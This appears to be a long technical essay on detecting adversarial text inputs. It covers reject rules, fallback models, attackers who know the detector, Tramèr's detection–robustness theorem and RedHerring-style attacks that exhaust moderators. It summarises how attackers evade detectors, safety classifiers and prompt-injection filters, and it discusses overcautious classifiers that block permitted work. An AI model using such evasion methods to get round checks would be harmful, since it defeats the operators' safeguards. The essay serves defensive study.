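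These measurements support their first premise. No detector here has a false alarm rate near the 1% the worked case would need, and several are far above 10% on short texts.

### Whose texts the detectors flag

False alarms vary most clearly with the length of the text. WDR wrongly flags about a tenth to a fifth of long reviews but up to almost half of one-line reviews, so people who write briefly are more likely to have their reviews rejected.

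Unusual vocabulary is another likely cause of false alarms. Rare names do little harm because the label seldom depends on them. The writers most at risk are those who express their opinions in unusual words. Suppose a reviewer praises a film as "wicked". If the word was rare in the training texts, a detector like FGWS might replace it with "evil", and the classifier's confidence in a positive label could drop sharply. Second-language writers who choose an odd adjective could be flagged for the same reason.

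This is a conjecture based on how the detectors work. The studies break false alarms down by dataset and classifier, not by writer, so they don't show how often a detector would flag dialect or second-language writing. An operator could measure this by running the detector on non-adversarial texts from such writers before using it to reject inputs.

### When refusing is the cheaper mistake

A high false alarm rate is not in itself an argument against rejection, because a wrong label also has a cost. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a refusal costs *c*, which lies between 0 and 1. If the label is correct with probability *p*, then using it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Refusing is cheaper if *c* is less than that, so the service should

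refuse if *p* < 1 − *c*

Under Chow's rule, named after the pattern recognition researcher C. K. Chow, a service should refuse whenever the label is less than 80% likely to be correct, if a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error. With two labels, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the service should never refuse if a refusal is more than half as bad as an error.

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) note in *When Not to Classify* that an image classifier with the option to refuse can make the decisions with the lowest expected cost if the operator knows what errors and refusals cost. They criticise research on attacks for assuming that the classifier must always choose a label.

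To apply the rule, an operator needs to know *p*, and the obvious estimate is the classifier's confidence. This may work well enough for ordinary texts, but attackers can manipulate it. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips often leaves a low confidence, such as the 54% for the news story with the "hoax battalion leiter", which a service with an 80% threshold would reject. Yoo and colleagues instead made TextFooler continue until the classifier was more than 90% confident in the wrong label. In one of their tests, this raised the average number of queries from 625 to 786. The label then has no chance of being correct, but the operator sees a confidence above 90%. Raising the threshold further would reject some of these texts, but also every ordinary text whose confidence is below the new threshold.

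A detector offers another estimate. Assume that the classifier mislabels every altered text and correctly labels every normal one. A flagged text then has a wrong label with a probability equal to the detector's precision, and Chow's rule becomes

reject flagged texts if *c* < precision

In the worked case, rejection makes sense only if a refusal does less than 9% as much harm as a wrong label. If the false alarm rate were 1%, that limit would rise to about 50%. The true limits are slightly higher, because the classifier also mislabels some of the normal texts that the detector flags.

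Rejecting the inputs that a detector flags can make sense for one service but not for another, even if both use the same detector. A mail provider may decide that holding back a legitimate message does less than a tenth of the harm of delivering a link that steals a password. A company that sorts customer complaints by topic would probably not make the same judgment, because putting a complaint in the wrong queue does less harm than refusing to read it.

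### The case for discarding altered texts

Yoo and colleagues argue that some services should discard altered texts even if they could label them correctly. A company that classifies reviews, for example, wants to know what its customers think. A review that an attacker has planted is not evidence of that, so repairing it and labelling it correctly would only add the attacker's opinion to the count.

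Miller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking who sends an input and who receives the answer. If an attacker intercepts an honest person's image and alters it on its way to the classifier, a correct label is useful as long as it reaches that person or another intended recipient. If the attacker instead alters and submits one of their own images, a correct label benefits only the attacker, and Miller and colleagues think the service has no reason to provide one.

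Most adversarial texts belong to the second case, because spammers and fake reviewers write their own material. Spam doesn't quite fit the argument, since the recipient benefits from a correct label. But labeling spam correctly and rejecting it as altered have nearly the same effect, because both keep it out of the inbox.

The case for discarding flagged texts depends on the service being able to tell which texts are altered. When most flagged texts are honest, discarding them can distort a survey more than the attack would. For example, suppose that 60% of the 99,000 honest reviews in the worked case are positive, and that the detector flags 6% of the positive reviews and 16% of the negative ones, for the same total of 9,900 false alarms. Once these are discarded, 62.7% of the remaining honest reviews are positive, an error of 2.7 percentage points. If the service had kept every review and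 the classifier had counted all 1,000 altered ones as positive, the result would have been 60.4%, an error of 0.4 points.

These flag rates are invented. If the detector flagged positive and negative reviews equally often, discarding the flagged reviews would not cause this error. The company would lose a tenth of its honest data, which it could tolerate. Operators who want to discard texts should therefore check whether the false alarms are related to what they are measuring. Miller and colleagues expect detection followed by classification to work for a service with both honest users and attackers if the operator sets the false alarm rate low enough.

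### Services that owe their users an answer

Dong and colleagues don't test the second premise, that services such as Wikipedia and GitHub cannot refuse an edit. It is too strong, because large platforms refuse and remove contributions all the time, though they often have to reverse these decisions. The European Commission counted almost 50 million reversals in two years. The premise is more convincing if it means that Wikipedia and GitHub lose more by refusing a contribution than a review site does. A discarded review is one of thousands, and its writer may never notice. When a service refuses a correction to an encyclopedia article or a bug fix, it loses a specific piece of work, and the contributor may not come back if the refusal is unexplained. In the terms of Chow's rule, *c* is high for these services, so they should reject flagged texts only if the detector is very precise.

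Dong and colleagues' suggestion to correct a suspicious edit works for honest contributors, but the platform still has to refuse malicious ones. If someone alters an insult so that a toxicity classifier labels it harmless, a successful correction restores the label "toxic", and the platform still has to decide whether to publish the comment. It can now refuse the comment for what it says rather than for looking altered, a reason that is easier for the platform to explain and for the writer to dispute.

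### Asking a person

An operator can also send flagged inputs to a human moderator instead of rejecting them. *RedHerring Attack* describes a spam filter whose operator does this because rejecting every flagged message would frustrate users with too many false alarms. The paper also describes a website that runs the classifier first when screening posts. The detector checks only the posts that the classifier would let through, and a moderator reads the ones it flags. This order saves work because blocked posts don't need to be checked, since an attacker who wants to publish a forbidden post gains nothing from having it blocked.

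Even so, a low base rate makes manual checking expensive. In the worked case, moderators would have to read 10,885 flagged reviews to find 985 altered ones. *RedHerring Attack* paid its annotators $20 each to judge 120 texts, or about 17 cents per text. At that rate, reading every flagged review once would cost about $1,800, or $1.84 for each altered review found. This is a modest sum for a bank that screens for phishing, but not for a free forum. An attacker can also raise the cost by deliberately triggering false alarms.

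People aren't very good at telling whether a text is altered, either. The three annotators saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the larger study by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, participants suspected 21.4% of unaltered texts of being altered.

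But a moderator can give the text the right label, which is what the service needs, without deciding whether anyone has tampered with it. Participants in the same study labelled 88.8% of the unaltered texts correctly, including many they suspected had been altered. A false alarm that leads to human review therefore makes an honest user wait, but the user usually still gets the right result.

### Waiting and asking again

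*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that hackers are such a small share of users that, even with a good detector, a user who triggers an alarm may still be more likely to be a normal user than a hacker. Acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course.

A text service could wait for more evidence by counting flags per account. Suppose that 1% of accounts send only altered texts and the rest send only normal ones. In the worked case, each flag multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 98.5/10, or 9.85. If the detector flags an account's first text, the account has a 9% chance of being malicious. The chance rises to about 50% if the detector also flags the second text, and to about 91% if it flags the third as well.

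This calculation is too optimistic because it treats each flag as independent. If the detector flags someone because of their dialect, it will probably flag their next text for the same reason, so three flags provide little more evidence of an attack than one. Waiting for repeated flags also lets the first altered texts through, and it fails against attackers who open a new account for every message.

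A service can also ask the writer to rephrase a flagged text. Similarly, Miller and colleagues recommend that a clinic that detects a tampered scan take a new one before making a diagnosis. An honest writer loses a minute, and the new wording may avoid the word that caused the alarm. But an attacker also gets another try. If the detector misses 1.5% of altered texts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 26% chance of getting through in 20 tries. The service would have to limit the number of attempts, and it would still reject a writer who reached the limit.

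### Passing the request to another model

Safeguard classifiers provide a prominent recent example of a milder response. They detect dangerous requests rather than altered texts, but their operators must also decide what to do with flagged inputs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the system the company launched in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered requests to Fable 5 that a classifier flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as attempts to extract Fable 5's abilities to train a competing model. Users were notified when this happened. Anthropic considers this a far better experience than an outright refusal.

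Under Chow's rule, a milder response lowers *c*, which makes it reasonable to flag more requests. Anthropic also considered missed threats very harmful, because it feared that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon. It explained in August that it had therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would cause many false alarms. The company preferred this to delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifiers.

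At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it is not a false alarm rate. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are dangerous, cannot exceed the share of all sessions that are dangerous divided by the share that are flagged. If one session in 1,000 was dangerous and 5% were flagged, at most 2% of the flagged sessions were dangerous.

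An average over all sessions also hides which users get the false alarms. A biology student would have run into the safeguards constantly, while a novelist might never have seen them. Silicon Canals reports that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests and professional research with possible harmful uses. If nearly all the fallbacks that disappeared were harmless, at most about 15% of the original ones were for requests Anthropic still wanted to block. This indirect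 estimate of a deployed classifier's precision is in the same range as the 9% in the worked case.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The weaker model also does not answer every blocked request. Anthropic's support page, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, lists attempts to extract the model's reasoning among the requests that get no answer.

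A fallback can also cause problems that a refusal would not. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were measuring. Silicon Canals describes a further restriction that gave users developing frontier language models worse help without notifying them. Users who don't know a classifier has flagged them can't rephrase the request or complain, so the operator loses its best source of information about false alarms.

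To avoid wrong labels, a service that classifies reviews or emails would send flagged texts to a slower, more expensive and more accurate model. Anthropic instead falls back to a weaker model, because a strong answer could do harm. In the worked case, the service would call the expensive model 10,885 times instead of 100,000. The 9,900 honest writers flagged by mistake would still get a label, probably a better one than the small classifier would have given them.

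## Attackers who know about the detector

Recent benchmarks report detection rates above 95% for altered texts, but the attackers in those benchmarks targeted a classifier with no detector in front of it. The high rates therefore don't establish that detecting an altered text is easier than classifying it correctly, though it seems easier because a detector only has to flag the text, without finding the right label.

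A real attacker may know about the detector. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of the system. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Rejection also makes a detector harder to hide. If a service returns an error message whenever its detector flags a text, an attacker can probe the detector just as they would the classifier.

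### Ten detectors for images

Researchers on image classification faced this problem first. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten image detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- With zero knowledge, the attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the classifier alone.
- With limited knowledge, the attacker knows what kind of detector the operator uses and how the operator trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
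- With perfect knowledge, the attacker also has the detector's parameters.

Their main idea was to treat the classifier and the detector as one classifier with an extra label, "altered". Let *Z*(*x*)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for label *i*, and let *D*(*x*) be a detector score that is positive when the detector flags the image. The scores of the combined classifier *G* are

*G*(*x*)ᵢ = *Z*(*x*)ᵢ for each of the *N* ordinary labels

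*G*(*x*)ₙ₊₁ = (*D*(*x*) + 1) × max *Z*(*x*)ⱼ for the label "altered"

If *D*(*x*) is positive, the extra label gets the highest score (assuming the highest ordinary logit is positive). If *D*(*x*) is negative, an ordinary label does. An image that *G* assigns to a wrong ordinary label therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector. The attacker can look for such an image with a standard gradient attack.

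Carlini and Wagner measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The table shows three of their results, on handwritten digits and small colour photographs.

| Detector | Images | Caught, attacker unaware | Average change, no detector | Average change, attacker knows the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an "altered" label | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
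| Second network that reads the first one's inner layers | Photographs | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Random dropout | Digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first detector caught nearly every attack by people who didn't know about it. Attackers who did know evaded it every time, with only a 10% larger change. Carlini and Wagner found that five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Attackers with limited knowledge often succeeded too. By training a substitute model on separate data and attacking it, an attacker could get past the retrained classifier 98% of the time.

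One of the ten detectors worked much like RDE does for text, flagging images whose internal features lay far from those of the training images. On digits, an attacker who knew about the detector had to change an image by 3.81 to evade it, enough for people to begin to notice. On photographs, it failed even against attackers who didn't know about it, because it scored 80% of the altered images as more typical than the originals.

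Random dropout was the hardest detector to evade. It classifies an image 30 times, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and flags the image if the predictions vary. It caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it. They then searched for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On photographs, the changes had to be five times larger than without the detector, but they were still invisible.

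Text detectors might do better than image detectors. An attacker can shift every pixel in an image slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but changing text means replacing characters or words, often from a short list of candidates, and readers may notice each replacement.

### Tests on text detectors

*ADDMU* (Yin, Li and Hsieh, 2022) found that text detectors rely heavily on altered texts being close to the decision boundary, and proposed testing detectors on altered texts far from it.

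Yoo and colleagues had tested RDE in this way. Their attacker knew how RDE works but not the model's parameters, and kept altering a text until the classifier was confident in the wrong label. The table gives the results on long film reviews as AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random altered text as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Attack and classifier | RDE, usual attack | RDE, continued attack | RDE, continued attack, after fine-tuning | FGWS, continued attack |
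|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 97.7% | 94.7% | 95.6% | 87.9% |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 98.6% | 92.9% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| PWWS, BERT | 95.2% | 92.4% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 97.2% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 95.3% |

In the second row, RDE ranks five times as many pairs the wrong way round (7.1% instead of 1.4%), although the losses look small. To recover part of the loss, Yoo and colleagues took 80 altered texts of the ordinary kind and fine-tuned the classifier in five steps to be as unsure about them as possible. Its accuracy on normal reviews barely changed.

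FGWS, the rare-word detector, scored 0.8 to 2.5 points higher against the continued attack than against the usual one. To get further from the boundary, the attacker had to replace more words, which introduced more rare words. Running both kinds of detector makes attacks harder, though each adds its own false alarms.

An attacker with full access could go further and search for texts that RDE itself scores as normal. Yoo and colleagues approximated this attacker by continuing to edit each text until the classifier had completely misclassified it. The resulting texts evaded RDE but had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals, so Yoo and colleagues expect people or other detectors to catch them. However, an attacker who optimised RDE's score directly, rather than the misclassification, might have found less clumsy edits. These flaws also matter only if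 a person or another detector checks the text.

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) gave the attacker access to the detector during the search. The paper's detector, RS&V, makes 25 copies of a text, replaces many words in each with random synonyms and adds up the classifier's logits over the copies. If the resulting label differs from the original prediction, RS&V flags the text and returns the new label. The table shows how many attacked news stories ended up with the right label, averaged over five attacks.

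| Defence | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker attacks both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| FGWS | 77% | 48% |
| RS&V | 86% | 85% |

FGWS lost most of its value against attackers who could query it. Attacks had done badly in Mozes and colleagues' own test when every substitute had to be a common word, but these attackers could use any word that got past the detector.

RS&V performed almost as well against attackers with access to the detector as against those without it. The RS&V paper suggests that randomness makes it harder for the attacker to find a good sequence of edits, since the same text can get different scores each time. But Carlini and Wagner's first attack on random dropout also failed, and they succeeded only when they searched for images that worked across many random settings. The RS&V paper did not test an attack that averages over the randomness in this way.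 One of its five attacks did slightly worse with access to the detector than without it, leaving 89.4% of the labels correct instead of 88.1%. The difference may be chance, but an informed attacker can always use the uninformed attack, so access to the detector should never make the best attack weaker.

### The test of the KL detector

Dong and colleagues tested whether an attacker could evade their KL test, which compares two networks. They changed TextBugger to choose sentences and words by how far they lowered the KL divergence, and ran it on 1,000 unaltered texts from each dataset. An attack on two or three networks counted as successful only if it also evaded the detector. The table shows success rates averaged over the possible choices of network.

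| Texts | One network, no detector | Two networks | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 64% | 2% | 0.2% |
| One-line film reviews | 77% | 26% | 12% |
| Long film reviews | 86% | 20% | 0% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the detector is resilient to white-box attacks, but the averages obscure large differences between pairs of networks. On long reviews, the attack succeeded 6.5% of the time against a convolutional network paired with a recurrent one, and 43.8% of the time against two recurrent networks. The protection depends on how differently the two networks process a text.

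The attack was also weak. Ordinary TextBugger, which takes no account of the detector, sometimes evades it by luck. In the published results, TextBugger fooled the convolutional network on 57.6% of news stories, and the detector missed 7% of the altered stories, so roughly 4% of attempts would have got past both.

| Texts | Ordinary TextBugger, estimated | Attack designed to evade the detector |
|---|---|---|
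| News stories | 4–5% | 1.6% |
| One-line film reviews | 16–18% | 28.4% |
| Long film reviews | About 7% | 6.5% |

The estimates combine tests on different samples, some of them small, so only large differences are meaningful. Still, on two of the three datasets, attackers who knew about the detector apparently did no better than those who didn't.

A likely explanation is that the attack used the wrong objective. The two networks usually agree on an unaltered text, so the KL divergence between their outputs is already low. To reach a text that both misclassify, the attacker will often have to pass through versions that only one misclassifies, where the divergence is high. An attack that keeps lowering the divergence avoids those versions. A better attack would first reduce both networks' confidence in the true label, then make their outputs agree. Carlini and Wagner warn that using the most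 obvious objective for an attack often makes a defence look much stronger than it is.

The low success rates therefore show only that this particular attack usually fails, and a better one might succeed more often. Even at the measured rate, 28% of planted one-line reviews would get through.

### Newer detectors

Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard against attackers who knew about it, though they call it "future-proof". Such an attacker could download the Google model that picks out the suspicious words, run it privately and choose substitutes it rates as natural, all without querying the service. Restricting the choice to those substitutes would leave fewer candidates, and no published result shows how many attacks would still succeed.

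Tests with adaptive attackers are more common for a related kind of detector, which looks for malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email for an AI agent to read. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports that existing detectors of this kind tend to fail when attackers paraphrase their instructions to evade them. The attackers in the study did not know the detector's parameters or threshold and could only observe how the protected agent behaved.

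They trained a new detector partly on attacks reworded in two ways: shifting the embeddings of malicious sentences and having a language model paraphrase the sentences. Paraphrasing tended to work somewhat better, even though nobody had optimised the paraphrases against the detector. A larger share of reworded attacks in the training data made the agent safer but less useful, and the best balance depended on the application. Their detector outperformed earlier ones in safety, usefulness or both.

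These detectors look for dangerous content rather than signs of alteration, so the comparison is only approximate. An attacker who paraphrases a malicious instruction has to preserve its effect on the agent, much as a spammer has to keep the sales pitch.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Failed defences can't show that detection is hard in general, since someone might build a better one. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a link between detection and classification.

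Let *g* be a classifier with a detector, so that for any text it returns either a label or "reject". Let *d* measure the distance between two texts, for instance in word substitutions. For an original text *x* with true label *y*, call *g* robust at distance ε if

- *g*(*x*) = *y*, so it accepts the original and labels it correctly, and
- for every text *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ ε, *g*(*x*′) is either *y* or "reject".

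The first condition rules out a system that is safe only because it rejects everything. An ordinary classifier, which cannot reject, is robust at distance ε if it labels every text within ε of *x* as *y*.

Tramèr's theorem is that any *g* that is robust at distance ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier *h* that is robust at distance ε/2. Given an incoming text *t*, *h* works as follows:

1. Run *g* on *t*. If *g* returns a label, return that label.
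2. If *g* rejects *t*, search the texts within ε/2 of *t* for one that *g* accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such text, return a random label.

To prove the theorem, suppose that an attacker has changed *x* into *t*, with *d*(*x*, *t*) ≤ ε/2.

If *g* accepts *t*, the label is *y*, because *t* is within ε of *x* and *g* gives no other label there.

If *g* rejects *t*, the search must find something, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *t* and *g* accepts it. The search may find some other accepted text *x*′ first. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

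*d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*x*, *t*) + *d*(*t*, *x*′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So *x*′ is also within ε of *x*, and any label *g* gives it must be *y*. In both cases *h* returns the true label, which completes the proof. The argument applies to each original text separately, so if *g* is robust on 80% of texts, *h* is robust on at least 80%.

Suppose *g* is robust against four synonym swaps. An attacker takes the positive review "A charming film with a thin plot" and makes two swaps to get "A quaint film with a thin storyline". The detector rejects this version, so *h* searches all texts within two swaps of it. It might find "A quaint movie with a slim storyline" before the original. That text is two swaps from the attacker's version and four from the original, so if *g* accepts it, the label must be "positive".

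The guarantee no longer holds after three swaps. The original is outside the search radius, and an accepted text that *h* finds could be five swaps from the original, where *g* may return any label.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect or correct transmission errors. If any two valid messages differ in at least five places, up to four errors can't turn one into another, so the receiver can always detect them. If there are at most two errors, the received message is still closer to the original than to any other valid message, so the receiver can restore it. Searching for a nearby accepted text is like this restoration step, and it also resembles the repair of altered texts.

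Conversely, an operator can turn a classifier that is robust against two swaps into a detector by rejecting every text for which two or fewer swaps can change the classifier's label. If an attacker makes four swaps, the version with only two of them is within two swaps of both the original and the final text. The classifier gives that version the true label, so the detector rejects the final text unless it also gets the true label. However, the detector also rejects normal texts on which the classifier isn't robust.

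### The cost of the search

The theorem does not guarantee that the constructed classifier is fast, and Tramèr calls it inefficient. For an image, finding an accepted neighbour is an optimisation problem with no fast, reliable solution method.

A text has a finite number of neighbours. The 20-word text with 10 synonyms per word has 19,201 versions with at most two changes, counting the text itself. At the speed of UAPAD, one of the faster detectors, checking them all would take about 46 seconds, which is slow for one review but possible. A 200-word review has almost two million such versions, and allowing up to four changes to the 20-word text gives about 50 million.

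The construction needs no additional training data, because it uses the finished detector and does all the extra computation when classifying a text. Tramèr considers this important because research on images suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. If so, a detector that implies a very robust classifier is nearly as surprising when that classifier is slow as when it is fast.

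### Checking published claims

This gives a way to test whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr took 14 published image detectors and compared each one's claimed robustness with that of the best known classifier at half the distance. Where a publication gave only error rates, he added them up:

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − false alarm rate − share of attacks missed − ordinary error rate

A detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on small photographs, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier reached only 10% at half the distance. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known one, though none of the publications mentioned this. Either the inventors had made a breakthrough without realizing it, or the detectors were weaker than they seemed. Most had been tested only against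 fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. On the same photographs, a certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at one distance, and a certified detector had 37% at twice that distance.

The same calculation applies to text. On news stories altered by TextFooler, RTD-Guard missed 2.5% at a 10% false alarm rate, and the classifier mislabelled 7.5% of unaltered stories, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 80%. TextFooler changes nine or ten words in a typical story. If RTD-Guard did equally well against every possible attack of up to ten swaps, there would be a slow classifier that is at least 80% accurate against any choice of five swaps. That would be surprising for a method that involves no robustness training, so the 97.5% detection rate is more sensibly read as a measure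 of how well RTD-Guard detects TextFooler than of how well it detects attacks in general.

Dong and colleagues turn to detection because no method of training eliminates adversarial texts. But by the theorem, a detector that reliably caught every alteration up to some size could be used to build a classifier that withstands every alteration up to half that size. Any obstacle to building such a classifier, other than computing time, is therefore also an obstacle to building such a detector.

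### Where the theorem applies

The proof requires a distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. Edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, meets both conditions. The number of synonym swaps also meets them if every swap is reversible and replacing "film" with "movie" and then "movie" with "picture" counts as two swaps.

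The limits in real attacks don't always fit the theorem. In TextFooler, for example, one word can be a candidate to replace another when the second is not a candidate to replace the first. Tramèr notes that the theorem does not cover attackers who paste a patch limited only in size onto an image, because two patches in different places don't add up to one larger patch. The same applies to an attacker who may insert one phrase anywhere in a text. For paraphrasing, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts.

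The number of edits between two texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "The film is now funny" and "The film is not funny" differ by one character, and a service should accept both. No system can be robust on both sentences, even to one-character edits, because it would have to accept the second as negative when an honest person writes it and reject it when an attacker makes it by editing the first. A robustness guarantee for text must therefore exclude such edits or apply only to some texts.

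The theorem concerns an attacker who finds the best possible edit, which many real attackers will not do. Someone who runs TextFooler without modifying it, against a service whose detector they don't know about, faces roughly the detection rates in the benchmarks. Those rates are useful to an operator as long as most attackers are like this. But if the service tells users whenever it rejects a text, even a careless attacker learns that something is catching their texts. They can then try to get past the detector or, as in *RedHerring Attack*, deliberately trigger false alarms.

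## Denial of service through false alarms

An attacker who knows that a service rejects flagged texts can try to evade the detector or trigger it. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes integrity attacks, which exploit missed detections to get harmful input through a filter, from availability attacks, which block harmless input, usually by causing false alarms. A virus writer wants a filter to miss the virus, while a dishonest merchant might want it to block customers from reaching a competitor's website.

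Dong and colleagues' third premise is that if a service rejects everything suspicious, an attacker can deny service to legitimate users by feeding it adversarial inputs.

### Who pays for a rejection

Rejecting a text affects the person who sent it, so an attacker who triggers the detector does not by that alone deny service to anyone else. If a spammer submits 1,000 altered reviews and the detector flags them all, the spammer gets 1,000 error messages. An honest review that arrives among them is no more likely to be rejected than usual, because the detector scores each text separately.

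A flood of texts can still overload the service's computers, and a detector makes this easier. Judging by Zhu and colleagues' timings, a service that runs WDR spends about 43 times as long on each text as it would with the classifier alone. The extra time comes from running the detector, so a service that repaired flagged texts instead of rejecting them would face the same delay.

Barreno and colleagues found few attacks on the availability of learning systems by people who had no influence over the training data. They suspected that such attackers had easier ways to deny service. They gave a hypothetical example of such an attack, against an intrusion prevention system that blocks any machine that sends it an attack. If the attacker forges the sender's address, the system blocks an innocent machine. Similarly, if a text service suspends accounts after several flags, an attacker who can post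 in someone else's name could get that person's account suspended.

In that example, the penalty applies to the supposed sender instead of the text. Without such a rule, the attacker needs some other way to make the flags harm honest users. They might use up the time of the people who review flagged texts, tamper with text that others submit, or corrupt a detector's training data.

### Using up the moderators' time

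*RedHerring Attack* is aimed at services that send flagged posts to a moderator. Its altered texts have to meet three goals:

1. The detector flags the text.
2. The classifier still labels it correctly.
3. Readers understand it the same way as the original.

A moderator who opens such a post finds a harmless text with the right label and no apparent reason for the flag. If this keeps happening, the company may pay for a new detector or give up on detection. A spammer would benefit because ordinary adversarial texts would get through again.

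The method resembles BAE, but it only adds words. It uses BERT to suggest words to insert next to the word that most affects the classifier's output. The attack takes the first suggestion that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label. If there isn't one, it keeps the suggestion that came closest and moves on to the next word. In one film review, changing "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh" made WDR flag the text as an attack with 80% confidence, while the classifier was 93% confident in the correct label.

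The main tests covered four datasets, three detectors and three classifiers per dataset, with up to 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows the average share of texts that each detector flagged before and after the attack.

| Texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 13% → 39% | 17% → 65% | 13% → 58% |
| Long film reviews | 14% → 34% | 11% → 82% | 23% → 44% |
| One-line film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 34% → 88% | 16% → 86% | 25% → 74% |
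| One-line film reviews (SST-2) | 37% → 92% | 26% → 85% | 33% → 74% |

The paper reports these results as falls in detection accuracy, which here means the share of texts that the detector passes as unaltered. Accuracy fell by an average of 62 percentage points for FGWS and 39 for each of the other two. The paper also lists "false positive rates", but most of these are the increases in the table, not the final rates. FGWS may have done worst because its threshold was very low in these tests. It flagged a text if replacing the rare words lowered the classifier's confidence by more than 0.05, and a single added word can easily cause a change of that size.

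The classifiers became more accurate under attack, by 3 to 8 points on average, because the attack discards words that would mislead the classifier but can keep words that help it. The attack also worked when the classifier was T5, a text-generating model. On one-line reviews, WDR fell by 68 points and FGWS by 76. According to the paper, better classifiers make the attack easier, since they are more likely to keep the right label.

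### Whether these flags are false alarms

*RedHerring Attack* counts every flag on these texts as a detector error, which is debatable. The detector is meant to find altered texts, and these have been altered. But they aren't adversarial in the usual sense, because the classifier labels them correctly.

Whether the flag is a false alarm depends on why the operator runs a detector. It is one if the operator wants to catch wrong labels. But if the operator wants to keep planted reviews out of a survey whatever their label, as Yoo and colleagues recommend, the flag is correct and rejecting the review hurts only the attacker.

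The paper's human study has the same ambiguity. Three annotators judged 40 texts altered by the new attack, 40 altered by PWWS and 40 unaltered ones, and agreed with the detector on 41%, 67% and 87% of them respectively. But *RedHerring Attack* asked them whether someone had modified the text to trick the classifier into giving the wrong label. When the label was plainly right, "no" was a sensible answer even for an annotator who had noticed an odd word. The 41% therefore shows that the flags look mistaken to a moderator, which is what the attacker wants, but not that the detector was wrong. The annotators also disagreed with the detector on a third of the texts from PWWS, an ordinary attack, so moderators may lose faith in a detector even when nobody is trying to discredit it.

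Moderators have to read the flagged posts whatever the flags are called. Suppose a site's moderators can read 1,200 posts a day and honest users' posts cause 1,000 flags a day. An attacker then adds 1,000 harmless posts a day. If FGWS flags 11% of them, the rate for unaltered long reviews, the moderators have 1,110 posts to read each day and can keep up. If it flags 82%, they have 1,820, and the backlog grows by 620 posts a day. After ten days, an honest user whose post is flagged waits more than five days for a decision. The staffing figures are invented, but the example shows how attackers could deny service to others by submitting only their own texts.

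To do this, the attacker needs a lot of access, because the attack queries both the classifier and the detector many times and uses their confidence scores. A site that forwards flagged posts to a moderator without notifying the poster reveals neither the scores nor the flags. An attacker could prepare the posts on private copies of similar models, but *RedHerring Attack* does not test whether such posts would also trigger a different system. On short texts, the attacker may not need to alter anything, because five unaltered one-line reviews cause about as many WDR flags as two altered ones.

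### Ignoring flags when the classifier is confident

The paper's proposed defence is to ignore a flag if the classifier's confidence in its label is above a threshold. Many ordinary attacks leave the confidence low, while the new attack usually leaves it high.

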